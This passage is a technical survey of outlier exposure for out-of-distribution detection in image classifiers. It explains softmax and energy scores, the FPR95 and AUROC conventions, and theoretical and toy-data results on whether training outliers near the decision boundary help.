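# Training out-of-distribution detectors on outliers near the decision boundary

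## Out-of-distribution detection, outlier exposure and the two kinds of boundary

Out-of-distribution (OOD) detection is the task of recognising test inputs that belong to none of the classes a machine-learning classifier was trained on. Inputs from the same source and classes as the training data are in-distribution (ID). By default, an image classifier for cats and dogs will label a photograph of an airplane "cat" or "dog". An OOD detector flags such an image so that a person or a fallback system can deal with it. *Out-of-Distribution Detection* (Lu, Wang and colleagues, 2024) points out that a medical diagnostic system without this ability will misjudge diseases that were absent from its training data.

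One way to build a detector is to include images from outside the classifier's classes in training and penalise confident answers on them. *Deep Anomaly Detection with Outlier Exposure* (Hendrycks, Mazeika and Dietterich, 2018) named this method outlier exposure. The extra images, called outliers, come from an outlier pool, usually a large collection of web images. The OOD images at test time come from a different source, since nobody can list in advance everything a deployed classifier will be given.

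An old intuition is that detectors should be trained on outliers close to the training data or to a decision boundary, because a network learns little from easy ones. Hendrycks and colleagues wrote in 2018 that the field had assumed this, but that real and diverse images were enough.

### Why a classifier can be confident about an image of no known class

A classifier with $K$ classes computes $K$ raw numbers for an image $x$, the logits $f_1(x), \dots, f_K(x)$. The softmax function turns them into probabilities:

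$$p_c(x) = \frac{e^{f_c(x)}}{\sum_{j=1}^{K} e^{f_j(x)}}$$

These probabilities sum to one over the known classes, so none can be assigned to "none of these". They depend only on the differences between logits, which the exponential magnifies. In a two-class network, a logit lead of three gives the leading class a probability of 95%. In *A Baseline for Detecting Misclassified and Out-of-Distribution Examples in Neural Networks*, Hendrycks and Gimpel (2016) fed random noise to a classifier of handwritten digits and got an average top probability of 91%.

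The features are also a problem, because training only pushes a network to learn what separates its own classes. Li, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions*, trained a small network on airplanes, cats and trucks and tested it on dogs. The features of dogs and cats overlapped so heavily that a detector based on feature distance did barely better than chance.

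*Why ReLU networks yield high-confidence predictions far away from the training data* (Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf, 2018) proves that scaling up almost any input without limit drives a ReLU network's top probability towards 1. ReLU units pass positive values and set negative ones to zero, so the network divides its input space into finitely many regions and computes a linear function (plus a constant) in each. Past some point, the scaled input stays inside a single region, where the logits change at different constant rates, so the gap between the largest and the rest grows without limit. Pixel values have a fixed range, so the theorem does not apply directly to images, but it shows that confidence does not necessarily fall with distance from the training data.

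### Turning a score into a detector

A detector needs one number per image, $s(x)$, and a threshold $\tau$. It accepts the image as ID if $s(x) \geq \tau$ and flags it as OOD otherwise. The simplest choice is the maximum softmax probability (MSP):

$$s_{\text{MSP}}(x) = \max_c \, p_c(x)$$

Hendrycks and Gimpel proposed the top softmax probability as a baseline score for OOD detection. They reasoned that this probability may be far too high on OOD images and still be lower, on the whole, than on ID images.

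Liu, Owens and colleagues (2020), in *Energy-based Out-of-distribution Detection*, proposed a score that uses the logits before softmax normalises them:

$$E(x) = -\log \sum_{j=1}^{K} e^{f_j(x)}$$

Low energy indicates that an image is ID-like, so the detector uses $-E(x)$ as its score. The two scores are closely related: $\log s_{\text{MSP}}(x) = E(x) + \max_c f_c(x)$. MSP depends only on how far the top logit exceeds the others, while energy also reflects how large the logits are. Liu and colleagues give an example with a classifier for CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes. A CIFAR-10 test image and a photograph of a house number received top probabilities of 1.0 and 0.99, too close for any sensible threshold to separate, but their negative energies were 11.19 and 7.11.

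### FPR95, AUROC and a trap in reading them

Suppose a detector scores 20 ID images and 20 OOD images as follows.

| Score | ID images | OOD images |
|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | 0 | 1 |
| 0.90 | 16 | 0 |
| 0.70 | 0 | 5 |
| 0.60 | 3 | 0 |
| 0.40 | 1 | 0 |
| 0.30 | 0 | 14 |

AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, is the chance that a random ID image scores higher than a random OOD image, so guessing gives 50%. Here, the sixteen ID images at 0.90 each score higher than 19 OOD images, and the other four each score higher than 14. That makes 360 correctly ordered pairs out of 400, or an AUROC of 90%.

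FPR95 is the error rate on one group when the threshold is set so that the detector gets 95% of the other group right. Lower is better. The same detector can have a different FPR95 depending on which group is treated as the positive class. If ID images are positive, the threshold must be 0.60 to accept 19 of the 20, and six OOD images get through, which gives an FPR95 of 30%. If OOD images are positive, the detector must flag everything up to 0.70 to catch 19 of the 20, and it raises a false alarm on four ID images, which gives an FPR95 of 20%. AUROC is the same either way, as Hendrycks and Gimpel note.

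Hendrycks and colleagues (2018) count OOD images as positive. Most later papers count ID images as positive, including those by Liu and colleagues and by Li and colleagues, and *Scaling for Training Time and Post-hoc Out-of-distribution Detection Enhancement* (2023). Exceptions include the widely used benchmark that Zhang, Yang and colleagues describe in *OpenOOD v1.5* (2023) and, judging by its wording, *Margin-bounded Confidence Scores for Out-of-Distribution Detection* by Tamang, Bouadjenek and colleagues (2024).

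The choice of convention makes a large difference to FPR95 in practice. Hendrycks and colleagues and Liu and colleagues both tested MSP on a CIFAR-100 classifier with house numbers as the OOD images. Both report an AUROC of 71.4%, but their FPR95 values are 69.3% and 84.6%, respectively. After outlier exposure, the AUROCs are 86.9% and 86.7%, while the FPR95 values are 42.9% and 65.9%. A reader who compared those last two values without checking the convention would conclude that one team had a much better detector.

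FPR95 can also exaggerate a difference between scores, because it is measured at only one threshold. Liu and colleagues found that replacing MSP with energy on an ordinary CIFAR-10 classifier cut FPR95 from 51.0% to 33.0% but raised AUROC only from 90.9% to 91.9%. Zhang and colleagues later found that the two scores were within half a point of each other in AUROC on CIFAR-10. MSP was slightly better on OOD images that resemble the ID classes, and energy was slightly better on the rest.

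### The outlier exposure objective

Ordinary training minimises the cross-entropy on labelled ID images. Outlier exposure adds a second term:

$$\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim \mathcal{D}_{\text{in}}}\big[-\log p_y(x)\big] \;+\; \lambda\, \mathbb{E}_{x'\sim \mathcal{D}_{\text{out}}}\Big[-\frac{1}{K}\sum_{c=1}^{K}\log p_c(x')\Big]$$

The left-hand term rewards a high probability for the correct class $y$ of an ID image. The right-hand term is the cross-entropy between a uniform distribution over the $K$ classes and the network's output for an outlier $x'$ from the pool. It reaches its minimum, $\log K$, when every class gets the same probability. The weight $\lambda$ balances the two terms; Hendrycks and colleagues used 0.5 for images. The outliers need no labels. In most of their image experiments, they fine-tuned a trained classifier with this objective for ten epochs, though training from scratch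 with outliers usually did better and took more computation.

Take a classifier for cats, dogs, trucks and ships, and an outlier showing a fox.

| | Cat | Dog | Truck | Ship | Outlier loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logits before | 5.0 | 3.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 | |
| Probabilities before | 0.870 | 0.118 | 0.006 | 0.006 | 3.14 |
| Logits after | 1.2 | 1.0 | 0.8 | 1.0 | |
| Probabilities after | 0.302 | 0.248 | 0.203 | 0.248 | 1.40 |

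The loss falls from 3.14 almost to its floor of $\log 4 \approx 1.39$, and MSP falls from 0.87 to 0.30. The arithmetic also partly explains why difficult outliers are appealing. The slope of the outlier loss with respect to the logit of class $c$ is $p_c - 1/K$. For the fox before training, the slope on "cat" is $0.87 - 0.25 = 0.62$, so training pushes that logit down strongly. For an outlier whose output is already flat, every slope is close to zero and the image contributes almost nothing to the update. Researchers call an outlier hard when the model strongly mistakes it for ID data, and often measure this by its MSP. A steep slope guarantees a large update on that one image, but what the model learns from it may not carry over to other OOD images.

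Liu and colleagues replaced the flattening term with one that acts on energy:

$$\mathbb{E}_{x\sim \mathcal{D}_{\text{in}}}\big[\max(0,\, E(x)-m_{\text{in}})^2\big] + \mathbb{E}_{x'\sim \mathcal{D}_{\text{out}}}\big[\max(0,\, m_{\text{out}}-E(x'))^2\big]$$

An ID image incurs a penalty only if its energy is above the margin $m_{\text{in}}$, and an outlier only if its energy is below $m_{\text{out}}$. For CIFAR-10, the best margins were $m_{\text{in}} = -23$ and $m_{\text{out}} = -5$. (The paper's main text swaps the candidate values for the two margins, but its appendix lists them correctly.) *Beyond Toy Benchmarks* (2026), a study of plant-disease images, still uses this method and sets the margins from its own classifier's energies on validation data.

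Whether an outlier counts as hard depends on the score, because the energy loss and the flattening loss can differ for the same outlier. Before training, the fox has an energy of $-5.14$, so with $m_{\text{out}} = -5$ its penalty is only 0.02. Adding 10 to all four logits leaves the probabilities and the flattening loss unchanged, but it lowers the energy to $-15.14$ and raises the penalty to about 103.

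Another variant gives the classifier an extra output, class $K+1$, for "none of these", and labels every outlier with it. The score is one minus the probability of the extra class. Hendrycks and colleagues found this variant less competitive than flattening. Bitterwolf, Meinke and colleagues (2022), in *Breaking Down Out-of-Distribution Detection*, trained the three variants in the same way and found that they performed similarly, which suggests that the earlier gap was due more to training details than to the variant itself.

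*Preventing Arbitrarily High Confidence on Far-Away Data in Point-Estimated Discriminative Neural Networks* (2023) proves that a suitably designed extra class stops confidence in the known classes from growing without limit on inputs far from the training data. Closer to the training data, how well an extra class works depends on the outliers used to train it. Li and colleagues trained a network on keyboards and porcupines, with cups and skyscrapers as the extra class. It recognised bottles and cans as OOD, since they resemble cups, but failed on hamsters and mice, which are closer to porcupines. This suggests that detecting hamsters requires training on outliers that resemble them, not just distant ones.

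### The class boundary and the ID-OOD boundary

The phrase "decision boundary" has two meanings in this literature. The class boundary is the surface where the classifier's prediction switches from one known class to another, such as from "cat" to "dog". The ID-OOD boundary is the surface where the detector's score crosses the threshold between accepting an image and rejecting it.

An image can lie on one boundary and be far from the other. A blurred photograph that might show a cat or a dog lies on the class boundary, but it is still an ordinary ID image because it certainly shows one of the two. A separate task, misclassification detection, deals with errors on such images. Lu and colleagues distinguish it from OOD detection because it concerns mistakes within the training distribution. Conversely, an OOD image may lie deep inside the "cat" region, with a top probability of 0.99.

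MSP can mistake ID images on the class boundary for OOD ones. The two leading classes have equal probabilities there, so neither can exceed 0.5, and any detector with an MSP threshold above 0.5 will reject every image on the boundary, ID or not. If the blurred cat-or-dog photograph has logits 5, 5, 0 and 0, its MSP is 0.50, compared with 0.87 for the fox, which the classifier was not trained on. MSP therefore wrongly ranks the photograph as more suspicious than the fox. Energy correctly ranks the fox as more suspicious, because its negative energy is 5.14, lower than the photograph's 5.70.

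Outlier exposure does not remove the mixture. Bitterwolf and colleagues worked out what an ideal classifier would output after training with the flattening loss. Write $p(\text{ID}\mid x)$ for the probability that $x$ is ID rather than an outlier, and $p(c\mid x, \text{ID})$ for the probability of class $c$ given that it is ID. Then

$$s_{\text{MSP}}(x) = p(\text{ID}\mid x)\Big[\max_c p(c\mid x,\text{ID}) - \frac{1}{K}\Big] + \frac{1}{K}$$

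With four classes, an image that is certainly ID but equally likely to be a cat or a dog scores $1 \times (0.5 - 0.25) + 0.25 = 0.5$. An image that would certainly be a cat if it were ID, but has only a one-in-three chance of being ID, also scores $\tfrac{1}{3} \times (1 - 0.25) + 0.25 = 0.5$, so the detector cannot tell them apart. The ideal energy score and the ideal extra-class score would separate them because they depend on $p(\text{ID}\mid x)$ alone. These results assume perfect learners with unlimited data, and the advantage mostly disappears on real benchmarks.

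Li and colleagues show that the confusion affects real classifiers trained without outliers. They collected ImageNet images that contain objects from several known classes. The classifiers were rightly unsure about the label, and uncertainty scores separated these ID images from OOD images with an AUROC of only about 0.6. The same scores also failed to distinguish ID images from photographs of striped textures, because the classifiers were as confident on the textures as on images of their own classes.

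Authors often switch between the two meanings. Hendrycks and colleagues say that an earlier method, which generates outliers with a neural network, places them "near the classifier's decision boundary". Hein and colleagues, apparently citing the same work, refer to "boundary inputs of the true distribution", which lie at the edge of the ID data rather than at the classifier's decision boundary. Tamang and colleagues use "decision boundary" for the line between ID and OOD scores. A claim that boundary outliers improve detection is therefore hard to interpret without knowing which boundary the outliers were near.

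### The usual datasets

CIFAR-10 (10 classes) and CIFAR-100 (100 classes) each contain 50,000 training and 10,000 test images, all colour photographs of 32 by 32 pixels. The two datasets share no classes, but some of their classes are similar, such as trucks in CIFAR-10 and pickup trucks in CIFAR-100. Larger experiments use the 1,000-class ImageNet-1K or its 200-class subsets, ImageNet-200 and Tiny ImageNet. Tiny ImageNet's images are 64 by 64 pixels.

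The original outlier pool for CIFAR was 80 Million Tiny Images, a collection scraped from the web. Tamang and colleagues explain that it was withdrawn from use because it contained biased and offensive content. Researchers now use 300K Random Images, also called TinyImages-300K, a cleaned subset that Hendrycks and colleagues prepared. Its smaller size should matter little, since 50,000 images from the full collection had worked almost as well. Zhang and colleagues built other pools from ImageNet classes and kept them separate from the test classes. They acknowledge that the two overlapped in an earlier version of their benchmark, which turned detection into ordinary supervised classification.

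OOD test sets are divided into near-OOD sets, whose images closely resemble the ID classes, and far-OOD sets, whose images hardly resemble them at all. The grouping in OpenOOD v1.5 has become standard, and *OODD* (2025) still uses it.

| ID data | Near-OOD test sets | Far-OOD test sets |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100, Tiny ImageNet | MNIST (digits), SVHN (house numbers), Textures, Places365 (scenes) |
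| CIFAR-100 | CIFAR-10, Tiny ImageNet | the same four |
| ImageNet-200 and ImageNet-1K | SSB-hard, NINCO | iNaturalist, Textures, OpenImage-O |

Zhang and colleagues sorted the CIFAR test sets by content but the ImageNet ones by how badly existing detectors did on them. "Near" on ImageNet therefore means hard for those detectors, and only indirectly reflects similarity to the training data. Near-OOD sets are also easy to contaminate. *Decodable but Not Detectable* (2026) reports that one widely used near-OOD benchmark had a trained class among its OOD images, and that correcting the protocol raised AUROC from 0.326, much worse than guessing, to 0.911.

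### The first comparison, with and without outliers

In 2018 Hendrycks and colleagues compared MSP detectors before and after fine-tuning on ordinary real outliers. The table gives percentages averaged over several OOD test sets and ten runs, with OOD images as the positive class.

| Classifier's ID data | FPR95 without | FPR95 with | AUROC without | AUROC with |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SVHN | 6.3 | 0.1 | 98.0 | 100.0 |
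| CIFAR-10 | 34.9 | 9.5 | 89.3 | 97.8 |
| CIFAR-100 | 62.7 | 38.5 | 73.1 | 87.9 |
| Tiny ImageNet | 66.3 | 14.0 | 64.9 | 92.2 |
| Places365 | 63.5 | 28.2 | 66.5 | 90.6 |

The average gains are all large, but they overstate how much the method helps on near-OOD data. Three of the eight test sets behind the CIFAR-100 row are artificial noise or blobs, and on those FPR95 fell from 50.4% to 13.8%. On the five photographic sets it fell from 70.0% to 53.3%. Outlier exposure made almost no difference on CIFAR-10, the only near-OOD set among them, where FPR95 went from 64.9% to 62.1% and AUROC from 75.4% to 75.7%. It also didn't help the Places365 classifier detect scene categories missing from its training data (FPR95 went from 87.3% to 87.5%). The CIFAR-10 classifier improved more, with FPR95 on CIFAR-100 falling from 43.5% to 28.0%.

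Those difficult near-OOD cases are the best argument for moving outliers closer to the decision boundary, but later results complicate it. In 2023, Zhang and colleagues trained a CIFAR-100 classifier with outliers from 597 ImageNet classes. Near-OOD AUROC rose from 80.3% to 88.3%, while far-OOD AUROC rose less, from 77.8% to 81.4%. But half of that near-OOD group is Tiny ImageNet, which comes from the same source as the outliers, so some of the gain may reflect similar-looking images rather than a better boundary. On ImageNet-200, near-OOD AUROC rose by 1.5 points and far-OOD AUROC fell by a point.

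Being close to the training data does not by itself make outliers useful. Hendrycks and colleagues also tried CIFAR-10 as the outlier pool for a CIFAR-100 classifier. Its images are similar but cover only ten classes, and training on them hardly improved detection over using no outliers. In the same paper, diverse real outliers worked better than generated ones from near the boundary, and giving hard outliers extra weight improved detection of the hardest test images but made detection of noise slightly worse.

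## What mathematical models and toy data show about outliers near the boundary

Suppose ID data fill the interval from −1 to 1 on a line, and a detector sets its threshold midway between the edge of the data and the nearest training outlier. With an outlier at 10, the threshold is 5.5, so the detector wrongly accepts an OOD test point at 2. With an outlier at 1.2, the threshold is 1.1, and the detector rejects that point. Both detectors reject an OOD point at 8, so the closer outlier only helps with inputs between 1.1 and 5.5.

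Useful outliers need to be near the ID data and cover every side of it without overlapping it. If all the outliers lie on the right, training doesn't teach the detector to reject a test point at −2, however close those outliers are to the data. Adding a second outlier at −1.2 fixes this. An outlier at 0.9 is too close because it lies inside the ID data, and a detector that rejects everything from 0.9 upwards wrongly rejects 5% of the ID inputs if they are evenly spread.

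The threshold in this example separates ID data from OOD data. If the points below zero are cats and those above are dogs, the boundary between the classes is at 0, in the middle of the ID data, which is the worst place for an outlier.

### How outliers can reduce the ID data needed

Chen, Li and colleagues (2020) proved in *ATOM* that outliers surrounding the data can reduce the number of ID examples a detector needs. ATOM is a method for picking hard outliers from a pool, but the theorem concerns a much simpler setting.

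The ID data follow a single Gaussian distribution in $d$ dimensions, with mean $\mu$ and standard deviation $\sigma$ in every direction. When $d$ is large, nearly all of the data lie close to a shell of radius $\sigma\sqrt{d}$ around the mean. OOD inputs can follow any distribution that rarely produces points within $\sigma\sqrt{d} + \sigma\gamma$ of the mean, so the margin parameter $\gamma$ sets the width of the gap between ID and OOD. (Chen and colleagues also let an attacker alter each OOD input slightly, which widens the required gap.) The detector accepts everything inside a ball. A ball centred on $\mu$ with radius $\sigma\sqrt{d}+\sigma\gamma$ wrongly rejects at most a fraction $e^{-c\gamma^2}$ of ID inputs, for some constant $c$, and accepts hardly any OOD inputs, but finding $\mu$ is difficult.

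Without outliers, the detector can use the average of $n$ ID examples as its centre, which misses $\mu$ by about $\sigma\sqrt{d/n}$. Reducing that error to the order of $\sigma\gamma$ takes about $d/\gamma^2$ examples, and the proof uses another $d/\gamma^4$ to estimate the radius. With enough outliers on a slightly larger sphere around the data, $d/\gamma^4$ examples suffice to estimate both the centre and the radius.

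The proof works in two stages. First, the learner uses $d/\gamma^4$ ID examples to find a rough centre, within about $\sigma\gamma^2$ of $\mu$. It then searches that neighbourhood for the point with the fewest outliers closer than a chosen distance. The true mean is equally far from every outlier, so its count is zero if the distance is just below the sphere's radius. A candidate more than $\sigma\gamma/4$ from the mean is too close to one side of the sphere, so outliers on that side fall within the chosen distance and raise its count. If $\gamma$ is small, the rough centre is already accurate enough without the outliers.

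The table shows what this means for $d = 3{,}072$, the number of pixel values in a CIFAR image. Its values are calculated with the proof's unknown constants and logarithmic factors set to one, so only the trend is meaningful.

| $\gamma$ | ID examples without outliers | ID examples with outliers | Growth factor for outliers, $e^{\gamma^4}$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 61,440 | 49,152 | 1.1 |
| 1 | 6,144 | 3,072 | 2.7 |
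| 2 | 960 | 192 | 8.9 million |
| 3 | 379 | 38 | about $10^{35}$ |

Chen and colleagues describe the saving as a factor of $\gamma^2$, but this factor is a saving only when $\gamma$ is above 1. When $\gamma$ is below 1, the two requirements differ by less than a factor of two, and the unknown constants could cancel the difference.

The proof requires outliers on whichever side a wrong centre lies, and in many dimensions the part of a sphere near any one direction is a tiny fraction of the whole. Chen and colleagues assume that the outliers are nowhere much sparser than a uniform spread, but the number required, shown in the last column, still grows as $e^{C\gamma^4}$ for some constant $C$. In their example, $\gamma$ grows as $d^{1/8}$. The number of ID examples required falls from about $d^{3/4}$ to $\sqrt{d}$, but the number of outliers required grows exponentially in $\sqrt{d}$. For a CIFAR-sized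 input, the proof would require around $10^{24}$ outliers even if $C$ were only 1.

The learner needs far fewer outliers if they are spread perfectly evenly over the sphere, because it can then average them to find the centre. This takes about $d/(\nu^2\gamma^2)$ outliers, where $\nu$ is the share of the pool that lies on the sphere. With $\nu = 0.1$ and $\gamma = 2.7$, the learner needs roughly 40,000. In this version, coverage matters much more than nearness. The error of the average is proportional to the sphere's radius, so halving the radius would reduce the number needed by only a factor of about four.

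The theorem also covers a pool made up mostly of distant outliers, with some ID examples mixed in. The distant outliers don't help distinguish a good centre from a bad one, and the ID examples count against the true centre, so the learner keeps only outliers whose distance from the rough centre falls within a band. For this filter to work, the sphere must lie outside the ID shell by some multiple of $\sigma\gamma^2$. When $\gamma$ is above 1, that is farther out than the closest OOD inputs the detector has to catch, which can be about $\sigma\gamma$ from the shell. The useful outliers in this theorem are therefore not the ones closest to the data.

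Two-dimensional examples make the case for training on near outliers look stronger than it is in higher dimensions. *POEM* (Ming, Fan and Li, 2022) uses three Gaussian classes, with outliers spread uniformly at least two standard deviations from each class mean. As training went on, its method picked fewer distant outliers, and the ID-OOD boundary tightened around the classes. But a modest number of points can surround a cluster in two dimensions, so the example doesn't show how many points would be needed in higher dimensions.

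### A bound that rewards coverage

Yao, Han and colleagues (2024), in *Out-Of-Distribution Detection with Diversification (Provably)*, analysed coverage without assuming a Gaussian. They treat a detector $h$ as a function that labels each input ID or OOD. It trains on a mixture of ID data and outliers, and its test inputs are a mixture of ID and OOD data. With probability at least $1-\delta$, its test error is at most

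$$\hat{\epsilon}_{\text{train}}(h) + \epsilon(h, h^*_{\text{aux}}) + \sup_{h' \in \mathcal{H}^*_{\text{aux}}} \epsilon_{\text{test}}(h', h^*_{\text{ood}}) + \mathcal{R}_m(\mathcal{H}) + \sqrt{\frac{\ln(1/\delta)}{2M}} + \beta$$

The terms, in order, are:

- The empirical error, which is the share of training examples the detector gets wrong.
- The reducible error, which measures how far the detector is from one that is ideal for the training mixture ($h^*_{\text{aux}}$). It counts disagreements more heavily where the training and test distributions differ most. Yao and colleagues expect good training to bring it close to zero.
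- The distribution shift error. $\mathcal{H}^*_{\text{aux}}$ is the set of all detectors that are ideal for the training mixture, and this term is the largest disagreement on test data between any of them and a detector that is ideal for the test mixture ($h^*_{\text{ood}}$).
- The Rademacher complexity, which measures how easily the available detectors can fit random labels.
- A sampling term, which shrinks as the number of training examples $M$ grows.
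- $\beta$, which is four times the test error of the best available detector.

Only the third term depends on coverage. In the one-dimensional example, suppose the only outlier is at 1.2. A detector that accepts everything below 1.1 is perfect on the training data, and so is one that accepts only the points between −1.1 and 1.1. The first fails on every OOD point to the left, and since training can't rule it out, the bound has to allow for it. Adding an outlier at −1.2 rules it out. More generally, the paper's second theorem shows that adding new kinds of outliers can only shrink the set of detectors that are perfect in training, so the worst of them gets better or stays the same.

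Near outliers are also valuable under this argument, because one at 1.2 rules out many more thresholds than one at 10. But the theorem covers only adding outliers to an existing set. A method that keeps only the hardest outliers in a pool removes outliers instead, and the same reasoning implies that its distribution shift term stays the same or gets worse. Any benefit from such a method must come from something else, such as faster learning.

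The theorem also compares upper bounds on error, so it does not prove that the detector trained on more diverse outliers makes fewer mistakes. It relies on the generous assumptions that every outlier is truly OOD and that the available networks are flexible enough for a single detector to be ideal everywhere. Networks that flexible can fit almost any labelling of the training data, which makes the complexity term large and the bound loose.

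Yao and colleagues found the predicted pattern in experiments. In a two-dimensional test with three ID classes, a detector trained on ten clusters of outliers overfitted to them and caught only some OOD points. A detector trained on 1,000 clusters did better. On CIFAR-100, detection stayed fairly stable when they shrank the outlier pool but kept all 1,000 of its categories. When they kept the pool the same size but reduced the number of categories, every method they tested got worse.

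They also use the bound to justify blending pairs of outliers into new ones. They assume that a blend belongs to neither of its source categories, but that alone doesn't make it OOD. In the one-dimensional example, the average of outliers at −1.2 and 1.2 is 0, in the middle of the ID data. Blending photographs is much less likely to produce a recognisable ID image, but the assumption doesn't rule this out.

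### The gap between outliers and test data

Theories that assume a broad outlier pool may not apply to the pools people actually have. *Diversified Outlier Exposure for Out-of-Distribution Detection via Informative Extrapolation* (2023) argues that it is impractical, perhaps impossible, to define and collect the right boundary outliers in advance. Wang, Fang and colleagues (2023), in *Learning to Augment Distributions for Out-of-Distribution Detection*, worked out how much a mismatch between outliers and OOD data could cost. Under certain conditions, and with high probability, the expected loss of a trained network on ID and OOD data, $R_D$, satisfies

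$$R_D \;\leq\; \min_{\mathbf{w}}\big(R_{\text{I}}(\mathbf{w})+\alpha R_{\text{A}}(\mathbf{w})\big) \;+\; \alpha L\, W(D_{\text{O}}, D_{\text{A}}) \;+\; \text{sampling error}$$

The first term is the lowest combined loss on ID data and outliers that any network weights $\mathbf{w}$ can reach, where $\alpha$ scales the outlier loss. In the second term, $W$ is the Wasserstein distance, the smallest average distance the outliers would have to move for their distribution to match that of the OOD data. $L$ limits how quickly the outlier loss can change as an input moves. The sampling error shrinks as the numbers of ID examples and outliers grow.

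This bound depends on how close the outliers are to the OOD data, not to the ID data. If all the OOD points are at 2, the distance is 8 for outliers at 10 and only 0.8 for outliers at 1.2. If half of the OOD points are at −2 instead, outliers at 1.2 alone give a distance of 2, while an even split between −1.2 and 1.2 brings it back to 0.8. But if the OOD points are all at 10, outliers at 1.2 give a distance of 8.8, and the guarantee is weaker than with distant outliers. The simple threshold detector would still catch those points, because it rejects everything past 1.1, but the bound has to allow for networks, whose response may change again farther out.

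Li and colleagues may have found a real case of this mismatch. They trained a CIFAR-10 classifier with outliers from 597 ImageNet classes, and detection improved on most test sets but not on MNIST's handwritten digits. They suggest MNIST was an exception because its digits look so different from natural images.

Wang and colleagues address the mismatch by training on the worst outlier distribution within a Wasserstein distance $\rho$ of the original one. This replaces $W$ in the bound with $\max(W-\rho, 0)$, so a large enough $\rho$ removes the mismatch. But the first term can grow, because the network must also handle harder outliers. If the outliers are at 3 and the OOD points are at 2, a $\rho$ of 1 closes the gap, but a $\rho$ of 2.5 is enough to move the outliers to 0.5, inside the ID data. No value of $\rho$ is best in general, because the ideal one depends on unseen OOD data. In their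 CIFAR-100 experiments, training could fail when $\rho$ was 100 and the outliers moved in large steps, while a $\rho$ of 0.5 avoided the problem.

### Toy tests of generated outliers and of two losses

A small experiment can test whether near outliers also protect against distant OOD inputs. In *Analysis of Confident-Classifiers for Out-of-Distribution Detection*, Vernekar, Gaurav and colleagues (2019) trained ReLU networks on two round Gaussian classes centred at (−10, 0) and (10, 0). They placed outliers close around each class and tested on points spread over a square from −50 to 50 on both axes, excluding the ID regions.

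With the flattening loss, the network was highly confident about many distant OOD points, but with an extra "reject" class for outliers, it classified the distant test points as OOD. When the training outliers were spread over the whole square instead, both losses worked well and neither was clearly better.

The difference follows from Hein and colleagues' result that ReLU networks become very confident far from the data, where one logit outgrows the rest. For the output to stay flat there, the leading logits would have to grow at exactly the same rate as each other in every direction, and outliers near the data do little to enforce that. With a reject class, the reject logit only has to grow faster than the others. Vernekar and colleagues couldn't prove that training always achieves this, but it did in their tests. With the flattening loss, sigmoid networks had a milder form of the same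 problem, since sigmoid units can't produce arbitrarily large values.

This test also shows why the two boundaries need separate treatment. A two-class network already gives both classes equal probability everywhere on the class boundary, so an outlier there produces no update. In any symmetrical solution, the midpoint between the two classes, (0, 0), is on or near that boundary, and so is the distant point (0, 40). Strong updates come from outliers that the network confidently assigns to a class, which may be close to the ID data but are far from the class boundary.

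Vernekar and colleagues then tested whether a generative adversarial network (GAN), a generator trained against a network that tries to spot its fakes, could supply the outliers. Kimin Lee and colleagues had proposed this in 2018 and shown a two-dimensional example in which the synthetic outliers followed the edge of the ID data. But the classifier guiding the GAN in that example had already trained on outliers near the edge. Without that earlier training, the GAN's outliers were close to the data but, even after much tuning, covered only part of the edge and varied too little to improve detection. This is probably because the objective rewards the generator for placing outliers where the classifier is uncertain, which it can do without spreading them out.

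The gaps in coverage may also explain an apparent conflict between studies. Lee and colleagues found that a reject class worked worse than flattening, which Vernekar and colleagues attribute to the GAN's poor coverage. A reject class trained on outliers from only one side of the data is unlikely to extend to the other side.

Vernekar, Gaurav and colleagues (2019), in *Out-of-distribution Detection in Classifiers via Generation*, found the same failure in three dimensions, with two classes on opposite parts of a sphere's surface. They also considered MNIST, whose images have 784 pixels. Their model describes the digits with eight underlying variables, which leaves 776 independent directions in which a small change moves an image off the surface where the digits lie. By their estimate, covering all the combinations of these directions around every training image would take a very large number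 of outliers. Even so, a few outliers per image were enough for good detection in their experiments, which suggests that real networks can fill in some of the boundary between outliers, an ability the worst-case theory doesn't account for.

A more recent objection to the flattening loss concerns outliers that resemble one of the classes. In *AOE*, Wan, Jiang and colleagues (2026) give the example of a school bus shown to a classifier of cats, dogs and trucks. A flat target treats the bus as equally related to all three, although it looks far more like a truck. They argue that this flattening reduces the separation between ID and OOD scores, and they replace the flat target with a softened version of the network's own prediction. Their theorem gives an upper limit on the separation, so it doesn't prove that flat targets reduce it.

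The experiments are better evidence. Compared with ordinary outlier exposure, the new targets lowered FPR95 on CIFAR-100 by 0.64 points for near-OOD data and 9.11 points for far-OOD data. On CIFAR-10 and ImageNet-200, they lowered it by 2 to 2.6 points for both groups. If the gains came mainly from preserving resemblance, one might expect them to be largest on near-OOD data, where images resemble the classes most.

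### Assumptions that fail for deep networks on images

Chen and colleagues' Gaussian model has no classes, so it has no class boundary. Its theorem concerns outliers surrounding the ID data as a whole and does not support choosing outliers that the classifier cannot clearly assign to one of two classes. Chen and colleagues note that the analysis extends to mixtures of Gaussians, which would be more realistic, but the detector would still use fixed distances.

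Fixed distances describe a deep network poorly. Shifting a photograph by a few pixels can change its pixel values a lot without changing what it shows, so practical methods usually measure nearness by the network's features or outputs. These change during training, partly because of the outliers themselves, so an outlier that starts close to the ID data may be far from them a few epochs later. Wang and colleagues face a version of this problem because their theory limits how far outliers move in input space, while their algorithm moves them in feature space.

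The Gaussian theorem also requires a gap between ID and OOD inputs, and the cat and dog features in Li and colleagues' network had no gap between them. Outliers resembling dogs might still have helped by forcing the network to learn new features. This may be outliers' most important effect in practice, but none of these analyses describes how it happens.

Overlap is also harder to avoid in real pools. The closer an outlier is to the ID data, the more likely it is to show one of the known classes. Yao and colleagues assume this never happens. Chen and colleagues allow for it, but their filter works only because distance cleanly separates the ID examples in the pool from the useful outliers. In Wang and colleagues' bound, overlap would raise the first term by an amount that depends on the data and the network.

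The theory therefore doesn't settle whether to train a detector on a narrow set of near outliers or a broad set of more distant ones. With a fixed number of outliers, picking those nearest the data usually means giving up some variety. Chen and colleagues show that outliers help when they surround the data, and Yao and colleagues show that adding variety does not worsen their bound. Neither result compares the two options or predicts how near is too near for a particular network and outlier pool.

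## Experiments that choose the hardest outliers from a fixed pool

One way to test whether outliers near the decision boundary help is to fix the outlier pool and vary only which of its images the classifier trains on. Any difference in detection then comes from the choice of images, not from a better source of outliers or the quirks of an image generator.

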